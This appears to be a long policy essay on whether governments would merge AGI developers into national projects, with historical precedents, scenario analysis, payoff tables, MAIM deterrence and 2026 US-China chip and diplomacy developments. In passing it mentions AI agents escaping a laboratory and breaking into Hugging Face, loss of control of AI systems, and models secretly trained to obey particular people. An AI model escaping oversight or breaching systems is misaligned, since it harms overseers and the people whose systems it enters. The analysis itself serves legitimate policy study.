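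The aircraft patent pool of 1917 shows how a government can push companies to share something valuable. On 23 March, two weeks before the United States entered the First World War, the government's aviation committee proposed that aircraft makers pool their patents. It offered a royalty of 1.25%. Wright-Martin, which owned the Wright patents, had asked for 5%. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee promised large orders and threatened to take the patents if the companies refused. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and at once received contracts worth millions of dollars. The companies set up the pool on 24 July, and it soon included nearly 200 patents, as *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* recounts, but critics attacked it almost immediately.

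Historians have usually said that the aircraft patent pool ended a dispute that had stopped American companies from building aircraft. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that no such blockage existed and that government officials created the story. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2014), they note that the Wright side won its suit against Glenn Curtiss but never stopped him from manufacturing. They put the final royalty at 1%, at a time when Congress considered 5% fair for a single enemy-owned patent.

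The aircraft pool may have been mainly a way for Washington to cut the price it paid, which it could do because it bought most of the aircraft. It has much less power over AI developers, which have hundreds of millions of other customers. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business in 2026 and still did not give in.

The creation of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) is the best example of a foreign threat leading to a real merger. In 1919 the British company Marconi wanted exclusive rights to General Electric's most powerful long-distance radio transmitter. US Navy officers urged General Electric not to sell. General Electric instead created RCA, which absorbed Marconi's American subsidiary. By 1921, AT&T and Westinghouse had joined by sharing patents and buying RCA stock.

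The Navy had unusual influence because it had run most American radio stations during the war. Even so, in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett (2016) treats the government's role from 1918 to 1921 as an adjustment to the market's own solution to a patent deadlock. The case also differs from an AGI race because General Electric could keep the transmitter out of British hands by refusing one sale, whereas American developers could not stop a Chinese project by merging.

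| Case | What the companies joined | What they kept separate | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pool, 1917 | Patents | Factories, designs and staff | Cheap access to patents, until an antitrust settlement in 1975 |
| RCA, 1919–1921 | Radio patents and Marconi's American business | Most manufacturing, AT&T's telephone network | American control of long-distance radio, then an antitrust suit in 1930 |
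| MCC, 1982 | Early-stage research | Products and sales | Fourteen spin-off companies before it closed |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | A funder and a plan | Nearly everything else | Useful logistics software and self-driving vehicles, but no human-level AI |
| SEMATECH, 1987 | Research on manufacturing | Chip designs and sales | Better production methods, though economists dispute how much it helped the industry recover |

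In all of these cases except Marconi's American business, companies shared patents or research but kept the businesses that made them money. The AI equivalent would be a joint laboratory for chip design or model security. Sharing a frontier model would be a much bigger step, because the model is both the research result and the product. Only MCC and Strategic Computing were direct responses to a rival state's project. War drove the aircraft pool, and Japanese competition drove SEMATECH.

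### The merger in AI 2027

The most detailed account of how an AI race could end in consolidation is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It has two endings and is about two made-up developers, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. The scenario is based on forecasts and interviews, but its events are guesses, so it can illustrate how a merger might work but isn't evidence that one will happen.

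In the story, China pools its developers first. In mid-2026, Beijing is about six months behind and has 12% of the world's AI compute. It starts by making companies share ideas. Within a year, the best researchers are working in a group led by DeepCent, and most new chips are going to its guarded site.

The American companies do not copy this. In July 2027 the ones trailing OpenBrain lobby for rules that would slow it down. A month later, the White House makes a plan to use the Defense Production Act to hand their data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would equal about seven months of growth. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in a note that if the chief executives resisted, this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

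In one ending, the president carries out the plan. By then OpenBrain has used up its lead by retraining its system to be safer, and DeepCent is catching up. The government in effect closes the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept nominal payments and agree not to sue in return for places in the merged project. A committee of technology executives and government officials, including the president, supervises the project.

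Even in this scenario, Washington waits more than a year after China consolidates and acts only when the American lead has nearly gone. The merger also depends on the consent of the rival chief executives, which is the least plausible part given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The scenario does allow for some of the practical losses from merging. It assumes that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute but that the merged project can easily use only 50 percentage points of that, because the rest is in small clusters, has critical uses or would be too hard to secure.

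The scenario's date for Chinese consolidation has passed without any public sign of a merger. This counts against the timetable but doesn't help much in predicting how American companies would react to a merger.

### Why there might be more developers instead

A rival project could also increase the number of serious developers. Members of Congress like to spread money among many companies and districts. Strategic Computing spread its money this way even though DARPA had a single plan, and the Genesis Mission has done so on a larger scale. If a Chinese project frightened Congress into spending tens of billions of dollars, the easiest bill to pass might subsidize chips and power for every American developer that qualified. Weaker companies that would otherwise have sold to a competitor could then survive on their own.

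Officials may also want several teams because nobody knows which approach will work. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test in 1949 led the United States to open a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress created NASA the next year from an existing aviation agency, and NASA took over other government teams. But it bought rockets and spacecraft from many private companies, which remained separate.

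Makers of open-weight models in particular might gain. The House chairmen who investigated Chinese models already want American ones. A national project in China could strengthen their case by making DeepSeek and Moonshot stop publishing weights. American companies that had built on those models would need a new supplier, and a well-funded open-model maker could take the business. If the project kept publishing weights, small American developers could improve its models without paying for a frontier training run. Either outcome would leave more room for new companies.

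A secret Chinese project might even reduce the commercial pressure on American companies to merge. If Beijing moved its best researchers from public chatbots to a state programme, American developers would face weaker competition for customers abroad. Shareholders usually support a merger to win customers or cut costs, so they would have less reason to approve a defensive one, even though the US government would be more worried.

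Consolidation could still come later. Subsidizing many companies would achieve little of the threefold compute gain from pooling, since each developer would still train alone. If American models fell behind despite the subsidies, officials would have a stronger case for combining the companies. The most likely early responses to a Chinese project are therefore shared security and money for several developers. A common training run would probably require a visible loss of the American lead and a government willing to buy off the weaker companies.

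Chinese developers would have less choice if the United States launched a project first, because Beijing could make them merge. They would still face losses from duplicated work and incompatible systems, and incompatibility might be worse in China because developers there use a mix of domestic chips and several generations of Nvidia chips. Still, a foreign project would be more likely to push private developers together quickly in China than in the United States.

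### What companies did in 2026

None of the five largest American developers merged with each other in 2026. SpaceX absorbed xAI early in the year to form SpaceXAI, but Elon Musk already controlled both companies. The deal gave xAI a richer parent but didn't change the number of frontier projects, because SpaceX was not a frontier developer. Beijing's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus suggests that national rivalry makes cross-border mergers harder, even if it might encourage domestic ones.

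Companies cooperated more on safety but remained separate. The six that signed the White House Accord in September did not promise to share models, chips or researchers, and the frontier developers contribute to the Genesis Mission separately. The employees' open letter after the Hugging Face attack is evidence that staff at rival companies can organize together. But the signatories were asking for restraint, and many might leave a merged project whose purpose was to beat China.

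None of this tests the claim directly, because neither government has yet launched a project for the other country's companies to react to. As a starting point, though, the alarms of 2026 and the narrowing of some gaps with China led developers to make joint promises but not to train models together.

Early signs of consolidation would probably appear in public records. Partners that want the 1984 law's limit on damages have to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and the government publishes a notice naming them. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act also leaves a public record. A notice naming two frontier developers would fit the pattern of 2026 if it covered safety testing, but if it covered shared chips or the training of a common model, it would be the first strong evidence of a move towards a single project.

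## How the rival government would respond

A government that feared a foreign AGI project would be under pressure to act before it knew whether the project would succeed, while a company could wait to find out. The government would have six main options and could combine most of them. The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| Response | What it requires | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
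| Start its own project | Chips, researchers, money and a political mandate | Months to combine existing developers, up to two years to build new data centres |
| Steal the results | Spies or network access inside the project, and chips to run a stolen model | Days once there is a model to copy, but years to recruit and place a spy |
| Deny chips | Control over a supplier that the rival cannot replace | Days to stop shipments, a year or more to slow training |
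| Sabotage | Good intelligence and a way in | Days, though the delay might last only weeks or months |
| Threaten force | A threat that the rival believes | Immediately, if at all |
| Negotiate | A shared fear and a way to check compliance | Weeks for a first meeting, years for limits that both sides can verify |

The two governments are not equally good at these responses. Washington can cut off advanced chips, while Beijing's nearest equivalent is to restrict rare-earth exports, as it did in 2025. Beijing could merge its AI developers faster than Washington could. It also has more to gain from theft, because the best models are American. Verified limits would take both governments a long time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles, even though they could count the missiles from space.

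### What Moscow and Washington knew

The Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by stealing atomic secrets and starting its own project. Besides Flyorov's warning that physics journals had stopped publishing fission research, the Soviets had a secret British report, obtained by spies in late 1941, that judged a uranium bomb feasible. Stalin restarted uranium research in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a small laboratory the next year. By the summer of 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

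Stalin knew a great deal about the American project for more than three years before he made the bomb a top priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The war with Germany explains much of the delay, and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, also suspected that the spies' reports might be disinformation. Four years later, Soviet scientists tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

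Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its atomic bomb. It couldn't save more because the Soviets had the design before they had enough uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had tried to buy up the world's best ore, and he thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. He had underestimated how much lower-grade ore it could find at home and in Eastern Europe. A shortage of chips could similarly slow a government that stole an AGI model, since it could run the model but might not have enough compute to improve it quickly.

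When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government knew much more than the public did. Both countries had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites, and American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1956. President Dwight Eisenhower did not think the launch had changed the military balance, but Congress and the press did. Within a year the United States had created NASA and a new defence research agency, and passed a law to fund science education.

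Later responses were based on worse information. American politicians spent years warning of a "missile gap", but by 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. That May, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy proposed landing astronauts on the Moon. Soviet leaders did not approve their own Moon landing programme until August 1964, so for three years the United States had no rival programme to race.

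In both countries, the largest response followed a public demonstration. If this pattern holds for AGI, a government that learned its rival had started a project would mainly spy more and set up a modest programme. It would begin a crash effort once the rival's system did something spectacular. Leaders who expect AI to speed up its own development might not wait that long, because the rival could by then be too far ahead to catch.

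### When a project is the best reply

A simple payoff table with illustrative numbers can show how fear of losing and fear of accidents have opposite effects on a government's decision to start a project. Suppose each country scores 0 if neither runs a project. A country that gets AGI first gains 4 points after subtracting the cost of the work, and the other loses 6. A lone project always succeeds. If both countries run projects, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected score is ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1. If either country causes an accident, such as losing control of a system, both lose another 100 points.

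We first assume that one project has a 1% chance of causing an accident and that two racing projects have a combined 3% chance. Each cell gives country A's payoff, then country B's.

| Accident risk 1% or 3% | B holds back | B runs a project |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| **A runs a project** | 3, −7 | −4, −4 |

If B runs a project, A gets −4 by starting its own and −7 by holding back, so it should start one. It should also start one if B holds back, because it would then get 3 instead of 0. The same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries start projects and get −4, although both would get 0 if they both held back.

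Now raise the accident risk to 5% for one project and 15% for two.

| Accident risk 5% or 15% | B holds back | B runs a project |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −11, −1 |
| **A runs a project** | −1, −11 | −16, −16 |

A is now better off holding back whatever B does. Even if B has already started a project, the added danger to A from a second one would outweigh the benefit of a chance to win.

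Whether A replies with its own project depends on how much danger a second project adds, since A can't remove the risk B has already created. If both countries are equally likely to win, replying is no longer worthwhile once it adds more than five percentage points of accident risk. If the risk were 5% with one project and 8% with two, neither country would want to go first, but each would reply if the other did, because the payoff is −9 for replying and −11 for not replying. Talks and inspections would help most in that situation, because each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

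A country has less reason to start a rival project if it is less likely to win. On these numbers, a project is worth starting only if it offers at least a 10% chance of winning for each percentage point of accident risk it adds. In the first table, the second project adds two points, so a country with less than a 20% chance of winning should not start one, and should perhaps try to steal the result instead. China's shortage of chips could put it in that position if the United States pooled the compute of its leading developers.

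The assumption that racing adds risk has some support. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. But nobody can measure how much risk a second project would add, so leaders will act on their own guesses. Trump described the technology in November as "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A president who believes that would see payoffs close to those in the first table.

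Winning may also bring less advantage than leaders think. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not end nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once, using a plan it could never test. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements and communications kept off any network. If losing subtracted 2 points instead of 6 in the payoff table, restraint would become the better reply once a second project added more than three points of accident risk, rather than more than five. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* goes further and treats the contest as a long-term effort to spread AI through the economy, with no single finish line.

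### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government that can neither win the race nor accept losing it might try to stop its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

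1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others militarily, as Aschenbrenner also argues.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would use the system peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. They would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres.
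4. AI projects are easy to damage, because they need huge data centres and fragile supply chains. Each state, knowing this, should decide against a bid for dominance.

If this is right, a Manhattan Project for AGI would be self-defeating. The plan assumes that China would accept permanent inferiority. A huge, guarded training site would reveal Washington's intentions to Beijing and give it a target. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States compete in other ways, such as making more chips at home, and track advanced chips about as carefully as it tracks enriched uranium.

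In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later replied to critics and made the theory of MAIM more precise. They would tie the threat to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They also stressed that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, is a threat to strike first rather than to retaliate after an attack, and they compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

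The comparison with Iran is weak because Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and never attacked the Soviet programme. Kennedy's advisers discussed striking China's programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did not do so. These cases suggest that nuclear powers would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centres. Covert interference is much easier to imagine, since both sides could pretend it had not happened.

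### Whether the threat would work

Critics have focused on detection, because a state has to know how far its rival has got before it can decide to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that AI is much harder to observe than missiles. A state with bad intelligence could attack a project that was years from success, or fail to attack one that was weeks away. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would involve this danger, with or without their theory, and that inspections and ways to verify where chips are would reduce it.

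The answer is valid but incomplete, because poor visibility especially harms a policy that depends on striking in time. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, adds in Kreps et al. that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. A government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if AGI could never make one possible.

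The critics also doubt that anyone could draw a red line. David Abecassis, whom Hendrycks and Khoja cite, argues that a recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years more likely. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold.

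However, automated research is harder to recognize than a blacked-out city. MiniMax claims that AI wrote 80% of its new code, but even that would fall short of a recursion. An intelligence agency would struggle to tell when AI had taken over all of the research, including the choice of what to study. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, so there may never be a moment when an attack clearly makes sense.

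Hidden and dispersed computing would make attacks harder still. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that protecting them would slow the project. They are probably right about giant training sites, which Epoch AI finds in satellite images. A fleet of AI systems doing research might be harder to find, because it could run on the same chips and in the same buildings that serve ordinary customers.

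Even a credible threat might not deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. In the first payoff table, a lone launcher gains 3 points. If sabotage succeeded with probability s and cost the launcher 2 points of wasted work, launching would be worthwhile as long as

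3 × (1 − s) − 2 × s > 0, or s < 60%

The rival would therefore have to be able to stop the project more than 60% of the time. If sabotage wasted nothing, it would deter only if it were certain to succeed. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that neither side would want to abandon alone.

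Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway. They argue that the threat would still help, because such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the riskiest methods. If it refused all talks and fortified its sites, its rivals would at least know what it was trying to do.

RAND's researchers recommend nearly the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and prepare defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produces. Mazarr would add a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI development. He points out that the Cold War was stable because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a successful first strike.

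The disagreement could be dangerous, because if Washington followed RAND's advice to disperse its data centres, a Chinese official who thought in terms of MAIM would think the US was preparing to race. The critics have the better argument about open force, because the threat is hard to believe and hard to time. Hendrycks and his colleagues are more convincing about how states would behave without an agreed doctrine. A government that feared a rival's project would spy on it and look for quiet ways to slow it down.

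### Chips and talks at the end of 2026

Both governments have so far chosen gentler responses to each other's AI. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The official Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, does not mention whether it did.

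According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two countries also agreed to write an action plan for "strategic stability", a term that covers the whole relationship. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that AI makes, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

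None of these commitments limits how large a model either country may train or forbids a state project, and neither side can verify them. They could still prevent a mistake. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could use the incident channel to explain before Beijing treated the breach as an attack. Defence officials from the two countries also held two days of talks on crisis communication in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the official in the headline, also said that Washington was not seeking regime change, the kind of reassurance Mazarr recommends.

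Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Export rules already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, 750 H100s running for 100 days could do at most about a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-4, which is far too little to train a frontier model.

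The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Chips already in a foreign data centre can need authorization if the owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says existing arrangements have 90 days to comply. Officials will review applications case by case, so the administration could apply the rule strictly or leniently, depending on how talks with Beijing go.

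China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He would be unlikely to offer this if he expected AGI to settle the balance of power by then.

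The chip rule probably makes a Chinese project slightly less likely in the next two or three years and more likely after that. Having fewer chips lowers China's chance of winning a race and so weakens its case for entering one. But developers who lose access to foreign data centres will depend more on scarce domestic chips, and officials already seem to influence who gets those. The rule also gives Beijing another reason to speed up its lithography programme. If the programme succeeds around 2030, China would have both the chips and a recent habit of allocating them centrally. Groves's uranium policy failed similarly, because scarcity led the Soviet Union to search harder for ore.

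The talks make a counter-project a little less likely in both countries, mainly because leaders who meet four times in a year have less reason to assume the worst about each other's intentions. This effect depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally, and it may not outlast Trump's presidency.

These developments are too small to change the earlier assumption that an American launch would raise the chance of a Chinese one from 10% to 30%. With a 20% chance of an American launch, that assumption implies a 60% chance that the United States also launches a project by the end of 2031 if China does. The 30% and 60% figures include cases in which the same breakthrough alarms both governments, so the chance that one project directly causes the other is lower. The calmer relationship will face an early test when the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi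 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

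## Whether a government should run an AGI project

An American project intended to beat China could provoke China into starting its own, so even officials who believe AGI is close might decide against one. They would also have to weigh its domestic effects. Supporters say a government could guard the models better than companies do, stop the companies from racing each other, answer to voters and give the public the profits. Opponents fear that a project would give one executive too much power and remove the competitors who now check each other's work.

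### Guarding the models

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed case about theft. Harris and Harris, the two founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including intelligence professionals, former special-forces operators and staff at leading AI companies. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. American agencies can't legally spy on American companies, so Beijing may sometimes know more about OpenAI's newest work than Washington does. If Harris and Harris are right, faster American research helps China at least as much as the United States until security improves.

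Much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and parts of the text are redacted, so outsiders cannot check the strongest claims. Some of the cited thefts are public knowledge. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. Neither case shows that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights.

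A national project would share many of the private developers' security weaknesses. Chinese factories make key components for American data centres, and Taiwan makes and packages most AI chips, so a project that used existing parts might install Chinese spying equipment inside its guarded site. Many of the researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris want the government to tighten security at the private developers even if it never launches a project, so their findings support better security more strongly than they support state control.

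In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024), the research organization Forethought compares the security of one project with that of several. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so rivals would attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought expects a single project to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

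The disagreement is about whether Washington could protect three developers as well as one. If it could, security rules would solve most of the problem and leave the companies independent. The case for a government project would be much stronger if Washington had enough vetted staff and secure sites for only one developer. No developer had reached the required standard of security when Harris and Harris wrote, so neither side can cite a working example.

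### Fewer competitors

A single project would remove the temptation for American companies to skimp on safety in order to release a model first. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could slow the companies down without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for flaws in their rivals' models and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than the others.

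A simple calculation supports the case for one project. If each of three developers had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them would is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A single project would therefore be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 14%. That threshold is probably too generous, because developers use similar methods and would tend to fail in the same circumstances, which brings their combined risk closer to 5%. A project with three companies' chips might also reach dangerous capabilities before anyone knew how to control them.

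The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling compute could in theory add nine to 16 months to the American lead, which would give the project time to pause for safety work. But China might merge its own developers in response, and do so faster than the US. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and Beijing might try to slow it further by blockading Taiwan. A government that had promised voters it would beat China might also find it politically impossible to use its lead to pause. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would intensify the international race, though it concedes the opposite could happen if China lacked the chips to respond.

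In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue more firmly that the United States should avoid provoking China, because they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Beijing plans to put more effort into chips and AI adoption than into AGI, which supports their view of China. Their argument would be much weaker if China started its own AGI project.

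### Who would be in command

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would have only weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. In the worst case, a small group could use the models to seize permanent control, perhaps after secretly training them to obey particular people.

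Supporters of a government project reply that a private monopoly would be worse, because an elected president is at least accountable to voters. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's board existed "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. But Harris and Harris don't trust officials much more, and warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

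One proposal is to borrow from the rules for launching nuclear weapons, which require more than one person's approval for some decisions and set out who may act alone in an emergency. The project would have to settle its own rules before it had a powerful system, since whoever controlled the system could refuse to accept them afterwards.

The events of 2026 strengthen the case against relying on elections. When the government took what a federal judge called unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic, the company could sue and keep training its models, but the head of a government project could do neither. Voters would also struggle to judge a secret programme, just as the public didn't learn what the Manhattan Project was for until the first bomb was dropped.

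Forethought concludes that centralizing AGI development is probably harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion could easily be wrong. The conclusion depends partly on Forethought's view that the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. A reader who puts that chance at 50% would have more reason to accept a concentration of power in return for fewer accidents.

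Forethought also thinks the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. The government could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share slightly weaker models with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would answer part of Thierer's objection that state ownership reduces experimentation. But a future president could cancel this arrangement much more easily than they could undo competition between existing companies.

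### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government AGI project safer and takes no position on whether one is a good idea. She bases her proposals on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and supports them with precedents from nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing. The paper doesn't say how many experts she interviewed or how she chose among their ideas, so it offers informed advice but doesn't show how widely experts agree with it.

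1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Staff could object anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the dispute.
2. **Pause protocols.** Even a junior engineer could halt a training run, much as any worker can stop a Toyota production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Before each new stage, engineers would have to give evidence that going ahead was safe.
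3. **Board oversight.** Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block new training runs and risky uses of a model inside the project. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would check whether the safety measures worked. Another would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage and have no part in managing the risk, so that it had less reason to play it down.
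5. **A geopolitics division.** Analysts would track China's progress and plan for crises such as a theft of weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup by people in the project. They would work separately from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.
6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, including controls built into AI chips. One proposal estimates that engineers could make a convincing prototype in about 18 months.
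7. **A plan for automated research.** The board would limit how far AI systems could speed up the project's work. A thirtyfold acceleration could require thirty times as many hours of human review.

A government project could apply one set of limits without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that engineers will learn how to prove much more capable models safe before they learn how to train them. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A government that started the project to beat China would then be under great pressure to ignore the rules.

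The board is also less independent than it sounds. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members the same way as Nuclear Regulatory Commission members, one of whom Trump dismissed in June 2025. She leaves the wider danger of concentrated power to other researchers, so her proposals do more to reduce the risk of accidents than to answer Forethought's main objection.

### Who would own the gains

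In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over AI companies whether or not China is close. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men and treats its ownership as a question of sovereignty. He objects to a bill Anthropic is promoting, which in his account would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. He would use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies and would pay their owners nothing.

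His plan conflicts with the legal limits on seizing a company, including the duty to pay for it. The moral argument is stronger. If AI replaces a large share of human work, its owners will receive income that now goes to workers, and public ownership is one way to share that income. A government could also share it through taxes or a minority stake, without having to run the research.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose a takeover only if investors desert the companies. They argue that market incentives corrupted both companies, whose founders had promised to be more responsible than Google and Meta. Waiting for a crash would also make compensation cheaper. This route to a takeover is believable after October's fall in technology shares, and it doesn't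 depend on fear of China. It would meet the strict definition of a government-run project only if officials then took charge of training, which a government trying to rescue the economy might prefer to leave to the existing managers.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) are less keen on partial ownership. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they suggest that AI companies accept the idea of giving the government shares because the companies expect to gain more from favourable policies in return. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the companies' energy use and have the government support "public AI", which would influence private developers by offering an alternative to them. A large public AI programme might reach Carlini's $10 billion threshold without displacing any company.

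### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford University argue that the usual case for a race is self-defeating. They think anyone who wants to race must assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

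1. War becomes more likely, because a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, much as the theory of MAIM predicts. A rival might hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.
2. Losing control of the system becomes both more likely and more harmful. A state would gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very quickly, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. And a system able to defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it.
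3. Democracy becomes less secure, since the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

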